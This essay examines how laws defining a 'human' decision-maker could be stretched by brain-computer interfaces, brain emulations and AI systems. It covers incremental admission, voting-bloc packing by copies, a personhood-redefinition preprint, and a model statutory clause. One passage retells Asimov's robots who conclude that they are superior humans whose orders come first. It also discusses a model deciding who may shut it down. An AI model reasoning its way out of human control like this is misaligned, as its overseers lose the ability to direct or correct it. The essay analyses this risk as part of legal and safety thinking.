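Suppose a state, to protect officials who use brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), passes a law that counts a person and any device linked to their brain as one human decider. A lender then hires a man and uses a cap of electrodes to connect his brain to software that rules on loan applications. The man and the software, who legally count as one human, decide 40,000 applications in an eight-hour shift, or one every 0.72 seconds, while he watches films.

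Without the new law, a court could treat these as automated decisions, much as the EU's Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA case. But the law makes the software's output legally the man's own thought, so under an authorship test the only author is a human. The state could have protected its disabled officials by accepting the device as a way to express a decision, while still checking who made it.

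### One small step after another

Suppose a legislature admits emulations made from a complete brain scan. A family applies on behalf of a woman whose scan is missing 5 per cent, which technicians have filled in with a language model trained on her letters. She seems her old self, so it would be hard to turn her away. Each later applicant's lawyer then compares his client with the last applicant admitted. If each successful applicant has 95 per cent as much scanned brain as the one before, the fourteenth has less than half (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and the fifty-ninth has less than 5 per cent and is very nearly a language model.

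In a 2003 article, the law professor Eugene Volokh explained how such sequences succeed. Many people don't bother to oppose a small change, and legislators trade away small points more readily than large ones. A series of small steps can therefore reach a result that they would have refused as a single change.

A wish to be fair can have the same effect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Equality Slippery Slopes* gives the example of a state that funds only public schools and then offers vouchers for private secular schools. Leaving out religious schools then looks like discrimination, so some people who would have been content with funding public schools alone want to include them. Similarly, once the woman with the damaged scan is included, it seems unfair to exclude a man who is missing 10 per cent.

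Widening a definition in small steps can be legitimate. British women got the vote in two steps, at thirty in 1918 (with a property qualification) and at twenty-one in 1928. The trouble with the emulations is that each applicant's lawyer compares him with the last person admitted. A licensing board should instead check whether he serves the purpose of the rule. If the board needs someone whose judgement a vendor did not train, the man with half a brain scan fails, however closely he resembles the last person admitted.

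### When new members vote on the next admission

An extension can also change who decides on the next one. Suppose a body of 100 members needs a two-thirds majority for any fundamental change, such as admitting every kind of digital mind, but only a simple majority to admit a limited class of new members. Sixty members want to admit every kind of digital mind, which is seven too few. So they first admit 50 emulations who all agree with them. Now 110 of the 150 members, or 73 per cent, are in favour, and the change passes although no original member has changed her mind.

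The sixty did not need so many. If a share s of the members supports a change and the bar is b, the number of new supporters required for every 100 existing members is

100(b − s) / (1 − b).

With s at 0.6 and b at two-thirds, the sixty need 20 new members who vote with them. A three-quarters bar raises that number to 60 and a nine-tenths bar to 300, which is not hard to reach if the new members can copy themselves. At the two-thirds bar, the plan works only if at least 40 of the 50 emulations vote as the sixty expect.

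Volokh calls this a political power slippery slope. His example, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, is that letting noncitizen immigrants vote may lead to more immigration if they tend to favour it. Hoel and Aguirre similarly fear that AI systems would use rights to win further rights.

An anonymous note in the *Harvard Law Review* proposed using this method in the United States in 2020. According to Dakota Free Press' *Harvard Law Note Proposes 127 New States to Fix Unequal Representation* (2020), Congress would shrink Washington, D.C., to a few federal buildings and admit the city's 127 neighbourhoods as states, which takes only a simple majority. The new states would then help ratify constitutional amendments, including one transferring the Senate's power to a body that represents citizens equally. Ratification needs three-quarters of the states, or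 133 of 177, so only six of the existing fifty would have to vote with the new ones.

Congress has not taken up the idea of turning the city's neighbourhoods into states, but it may well be legal. In *Written testimony of Professor Richard Primus*, the legal scholar told a Senate committee that Congress has the authority to admit ten of them as ten states, though whether it should is a different question. The motive is not new either. Washingtonian's *Harvard Law Review Article Advocates Turning DC's Neighborhoods Into 127 States* (2020), though mostly light in tone, accepted the note's point about why Congress had admitted West Virginia and Nevada. The note's purpose was to make representation more equal, so this method can appeal to people with good intentions too.

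The 100 original members could stop the sixty by barring new members from later votes on admission. Support would then stay at 60 out of 100, and the change would fail. But the 50 emulations would be second-class members, with no say in who else was admitted. The problem would get worse as original members died. If 60 of them had died after thirty years, the remaining 40 would control admission to a body of 90, and any 14 of them could keep it closed. A milder rule would let everyone vote but require two-thirds of the original members as well as two-thirds of the whole. The emulations could then help block an admission, but they still couldn't force one through.

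It would be simpler to apply the two-thirds bar to the first extension too, so that the sixty could never begin. In Scotland, any bill that changes who can vote for the Scottish Parliament needs the support of two-thirds of all its members, or 86 of 129. The *Scottish Elections (Franchise and Representation) Bill* met that bar in February 2020, by 92 votes to 27. The members can't abolish the rule themselves, because it comes from an Act of the UK Parliament. A legislature that imposed such a rule on itself by ordinary statute could usually repeal it by simple majority.

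Even a uniform bar won't work if an extension changes the minds of existing members. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) reports that two-thirds of Scottish adults opposed votes at 16 before Scotland introduced them, and 60 per cent supported them afterwards. The society campaigns for a voting age of 16. The simplest explanation for the shift is that people saw sixteen-year-olds vote without causing harm. That is a good reason to change one's mind, but it would be a weaker one with emulations, because a host that planned to misuse its power over them could wait until they had more to decide.

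### One amendment that reaches every statute

A drafter who finds small steps too slow can instead change a definition on which other laws depend. *MVP* (2025), a preprint whose title stands for "minimal viable person", proposes this as the easiest way to give conscious AI systems full civil rights. The term "natural person" would include "any entity capable of consciousness, selfhood, and rational agency". Laws in the G7 countries already rely on the term, so the new rights would apply under all of them without further legislation.

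Under the proposed definition, protection from harm would increase with an entity's degree of consciousness, legal standing with its selfhood, and liability with its agency. Regulators would devise scales for all three, grade each applicant and adjust the rights that go with each grade. *MVP* assumes that all humans would qualify, because all are biologically capable of the three attributes, and that the average human would be the baseline. But the definition makes rights proportional to attributes "as assessed" and contains no such baseline. On a plain reading, someone with severe dementia could lose legal standing, and an enhanced person could claim more of it than other people.

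California's AB 2148 requires school staff to be natural persons. If the state adopted the amendment's definition, an AI system with a high enough grade could teach algebra, even though no legislator had voted to allow software to teach. A company might also qualify as a natural person. *MVP* accepts that if regulators adopted a functionalist theory of consciousness, corporations and insect colonies could count as natural persons to some degree, and that exterminating a wasps' nest might become illegal.

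The same amendment would affect elections. *MVP* acknowledges that every instance of an AI system might be a separate person, so somebody could build a voting bloc by starting new instances. It suggests making each instance wait as many years as a human child before voting, then admits that this "merely postpones the problem". It considers the policies that follow the amendment more important than the amendment itself.

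Legislators reserve decisions for humans for different reasons, and a single amendment would not prompt them to consider whether an AI system that deserves protection from harm should also sit on juries. *MVP* is open about its aim, and anyone who thinks conscious AI systems deserve full civil rights will see the amendment's wide reach as an advantage. But a less candid drafter could put the same sentence among the definitions at the back of a long bill on another subject.

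### A machine that decides who is human

Legislators might lose control of the definition without changing it, if the machine that has to obey humans also decides who counts as human. Isaac Asimov's 1974 story "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" is about this problem. His Three Laws of Robotics require robots to protect human beings and obey their orders. A manufacturer wants to sell robots on Earth, where they would meet irresponsible people as well as trained engineers, so its director of research asks a new robot, George Ten, to work out whose orders deserve priority.

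George Ten asks to discuss the problem with George Nine, the robot built just before him. They agree that a robot should prefer the orders of an educated, principled and rational person, and should ignore superficial traits such as skin colour and disability. They are better educated and more rational than nearly anyone on Earth, and they regard their bodies as a superficial difference. They conclude that they are human beings of a superior kind, and that their orders should come first.

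Each step is fairly reasonable. The rule against judging people by their bodies is close to Bostrom and Shulman's principle that what a mind is made of should not affect its moral status. The manufacturer's mistake was to let the robots settle a question that determined whom they had to obey. George Ten sought a second opinion, but from a robot almost identical to himself.

Asimov also imagined the opposite abuse, in which the definition is made too narrow. In his later novels, the people of the planet Solaria teach their robots that only someone with a Solarian accent is human, so the robots can attack everybody else without breaking the Laws of Robotics.

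Developers now write rules for real AI systems in ordinary words. Microsoft's draft code, for example, forbids its models to resist shutdown by authorised people. A model that had to decide for itself who was authorised could reason as the two Georges did. A safer design would keep a list of named officials outside the model and give each of them a cryptographic key, so that no argument could add the model to the list. However, the system would then obey anyone who stole a key.

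### Safeguards and their costs

Separate clauses for status, authorship and counting would stop the lender with the electrode cap, because the fact that the man was human would no longer settle whether he had decided anything. Irish disability law makes a similar separation. Under wardship, a court took over the affairs of an adult it found incapable. According to Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2023), a 2015 Act that came into force in April 2023 replaced this all-or-nothing status with several levels of support, and capacity now depends on the particular issue. The Act gave existing wards three years to leave wardship in stages.

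One form of support is an agreement to make decisions jointly with a trusted person. Arthur Cox's *Important update commencement of the Assisted Decision Making Capacity Act*, a law firm's briefing, notes that it is a crime to use fraud, coercion or undue influence to obtain or change such an agreement. Irish law thus lets people decide with help and deals separately with helpers who take over. The drawback of separate clauses is more litigation, since anyone who dislikes a decision can challenge it on three grounds.

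Under admission by named category, the legislature lists who may make a decision, and everyone else must wait until it changes the list. This would block an amendment like *MVP*'s and leave an AI system much less room to interpret the word for itself. The Scottish bill added two categories of voter: foreign nationals with a legal right to live in Scotland and prisoners serving twelve months or less. Holyrood's *Refugees to be given the vote in Scotland* reports that members rejected an amendment to add asylum seekers. A list can leave out people with a serious claim, as well as anyone the legislators didn't think of. A young woman who began life as software, for example, would need a new law before she could serve on a jury.

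A legislature can also grant powers one at a time, as the UK government proposes to do for teenagers. Under the bill described in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026), people could register to vote at 14, and vote and make political donations at 16. They still couldn't stand for the House of Commons until 18, the minimum age cited in an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). The bill was in committee in the House of Lords on 24 November, according to the British Overseas Voters Forum's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026).

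An emulation might likewise start by advising a panel, so that its members could compare her advice with the outcomes before giving her a vote. This works badly if she is so much cleverer than the members that they always follow her advice, because she then already controls their decisions. Whether a veto should be the last power she receives depends on the decision, since a veto over dangerous experiments can do little harm, but a veto over an emergency budget would let its holder demand almost anything.

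*Debatable AI Persons*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, compares fractional rights with "patchy" ones for AI systems that might or might not be persons. Fractional rights would give a system with a 15 per cent chance of being a person 15 per cent of a vote. This wouldn't solve the problem of copies, since an emulation with 999 copies in a town of 100 voters would have 150 votes against the other voters' 99. Patchy rights would give a system some rights in full and others not at all. Schwitzgebel thinks a state could more defensibly withhold voting and reproduction than speech, travel and protection from assault. He admits that any systems that really were persons would then be second-class citizens, and would prefer that nobody create beings whose status is in doubt. That advice would seem to rule out creating emulations too, until people agree on whether they are conscious.

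If the legislature must renew a category's eligibility every ten years, it can undo a mistaken admission by letting it lapse. But an emulated inspector whose eligibility is about to lapse has a strong reason to please the legislators, even though she may have been appointed for her independence. The expiry date should therefore apply only to new appointments, and sitting officials should finish their terms. It should never apply to protection from torture or deletion.

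A veto for unenhanced people would stop an enhanced majority from changing the rules to suit itself. It would add nothing now, because nearly everyone is unenhanced and an ordinary vote gives them the same protection. Later it might give a small minority too much power. If 1 per cent of a country's ten million adults were unenhanced, a majority of that group, 50,001 people, could block the 9.9 million enhanced adults, and anyone who wanted to buy the result would have a small, known group to bribe. The drafter would also have to define an unenhanced person, which raises the problem of Jaynes's patient with the pacemaker again.

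Outside inspectors can check implants and computers for secret control, which no other safeguard can detect. But the access they need would also let a corrupt inspector tamper with the devices. Using two inspectors from separate bodies would reduce that risk but roughly double the cost.

### The history of keeping people out

The argument that an emulation should not be given power because her host can pause or edit her sounds uncomfortably like past arguments for denying people the vote. In the eighteenth century the jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications for voters by arguing that the very poor had no will of their own, since others could control them. Opponents of women's suffrage claimed that wives would vote as their husbands told them.

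Britain eventually dealt with landlords' power over their tenants' votes by making the ballot secret in 1872. A legislature worried about a host's power over an emulation should likewise try to remove that power before it considers excluding the emulation. This may not always be possible, because a host could have powers that no husband had over his wife or landlord over his tenants. It could restore an emulation to an earlier state and ask her again, or create a thousand emulations overnight. Better hardware or stricter licensing might change what other people can do to emulations, so the legislature should record the fact that justifies each limit. Emulations can then demand an end to the limit when that fact no longer holds. If the legislature's only reason for a limit is that they are emulations, it is fair to compare the limit to past exclusions.

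Supporters of strict limits can answer that exclusion is easier to correct than admission. A state that wrongly keeps emulations out can let them in next year, but if it wrongly lets them in, they can vote to stay. Personhood law makes admission even harder to undo. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes corporate persons, whom the law creates, from natural persons, whom it only recognises because of facts about their nature. A legislature can abolish a kind of company, but under the United Nations' working definition, a natural person's legal identity ends with a death certificate. A government that wanted to stop recognising emulations as natural persons would have to argue that it had been wrong about what they were.

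But people who can't vote also find it hard to end their own exclusion. American women won a constitutional right to vote in 1920, 72 years after the Seneca Falls convention demanded it. By then, nearly everyone who had attended the convention was dead. *MVP* cites an estimate that AI systems would need 94 years from the first proposal to win enough public support for civil rights. If emulations are people, a delay that long would be a terrible wrong.

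The argument from reversibility is therefore a strong reason to delay granting power over others, but a weak reason to delay protection. A law against torturing emulations would not change who wins an election, so it should not wait. Even so, the exclusion from power should have an expiry date. If the legislature had to hear from the excluded every ten years and vote on whether to admit them, it could not keep them out by never discussing the matter.

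### A model clause

A legislature could put most of these choices into one clause. The version below covers official decisions and leaves general elections to separate rules.

> (1) Only the following may make a reserved decision: (a) a living member of the human species, whatever drugs, treatments or devices they use; and (b) an emulation built from the scanned brain of such a person, if the decision is reserved in order to catch errors. (2) The decision counts only if the decider understood the case, was free to refuse, and confirmed the decision as recorded. Someone who follows a machine's recommendation regardless of the facts has not made a decision. (3) Nobody with an interest in the outcome may control a device or computer that the decider thinks with. Independent inspectors may examine any such device or computer. (4) A person and all emulations copied from them count as one decider.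 (5) Only the legislature may add to subsection 1, by a vote of two-thirds of all its members. Each addition lapses after ten years unless the legislature renews it by the same majority. Every ten years, the legislature must hear from those left out and vote on whether to admit them.

The clause avoids the phrase "natural person", so a change to the definition of that phrase elsewhere would not affect it. It also does not require birth, so a child from an artificial womb qualifies. Subsection 5 would need to be protected by a constitution or other higher law, as the Scottish rule is.

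### Six cases

| Case | Right kind of decider? | Her own decision? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on stimulants | Yes | Yes | One |
| Speech-BCI user | Yes | Yes, once she confirms the text | One |
| Reviewer who approves everything | Yes | No, if tests show that the facts make no difference to her | None |
| Emulation with a living original | Only for catching errors | Yes, if her host has no interest in the outcome | One, together with the original |
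| Two copies as co-signers | Only for catching errors | Yes | One, so the second signature is missing |
| Language model trained on a dead judge's rulings | No | Does not arise | None |

The person on stimulants is the easiest case. A reactor inspector who takes modafinil to get through her thirtieth hour awake also counts as human. Her working that long may endanger people who live nearby, but rules on working hours can deal with that risk without questioning whether she is human.

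The speech-BCI user qualifies too, but the clause is harder on her than on her colleagues. Everybody has to confirm the recorded decision, which takes most people a second but may take her a minute and a good deal of effort. If she is too tired to confirm it at the end of a long hearing, her decision doesn't count. The panel should let her confirm it the next morning, even though everyone else then has to wait for the result.

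Suppose an agency waits two years before it tests the reviewer who approves everything, and then finds that she never looks at the facts. Under subsection 2, she has made no decisions in that time, so every family whose benefits she approved would have received them unlawfully, through no fault of their own. A drafter should add that approvals stand unless the recipient knew of the problem, and that anyone she turned down can have a fresh decision.

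The emulation with a living original may check pupils' marks but may not sit on the parole board, even if she judges people better than the current members do. If the original applies to check the same marks, the two count as one checker, and the clause does not settle which should have the job. The school could keep whichever it appointed first. The two would still count as one under the clause forty years later, when they might be as different as the nurse and the rancher. The legislature could admit long-separated copies as a new category, but the clause is unfair to them until two-thirds of its members agree to do so.

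The two copies can't provide both of the signatures needed on a biometric match, which is the right result if they separated last week. But identical twins who trained together and rely on the same software count as two people, so the agency would still need to test its pairs of signers for shared errors.

The language model fails even if it predicts the dead judge's rulings perfectly. This may seem wasteful to a defendant who has waited two years for a hearing and would gladly accept the model's verdict tomorrow. A living judge could use that verdict as advice, but she would have to meet the requirements of subsection 2 herself.

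A vendor might get round the clause by combining the model with an emulation. If the only scan of the judge's brain was damaged, the vendor could fill the gaps with the model trained on the rulings and argue that the result was still "built from" a scanned brain. The clause doesn't say how much of the brain must come from the scan, so a court would have to set a minimum and would then face applicants who fell just short of it.
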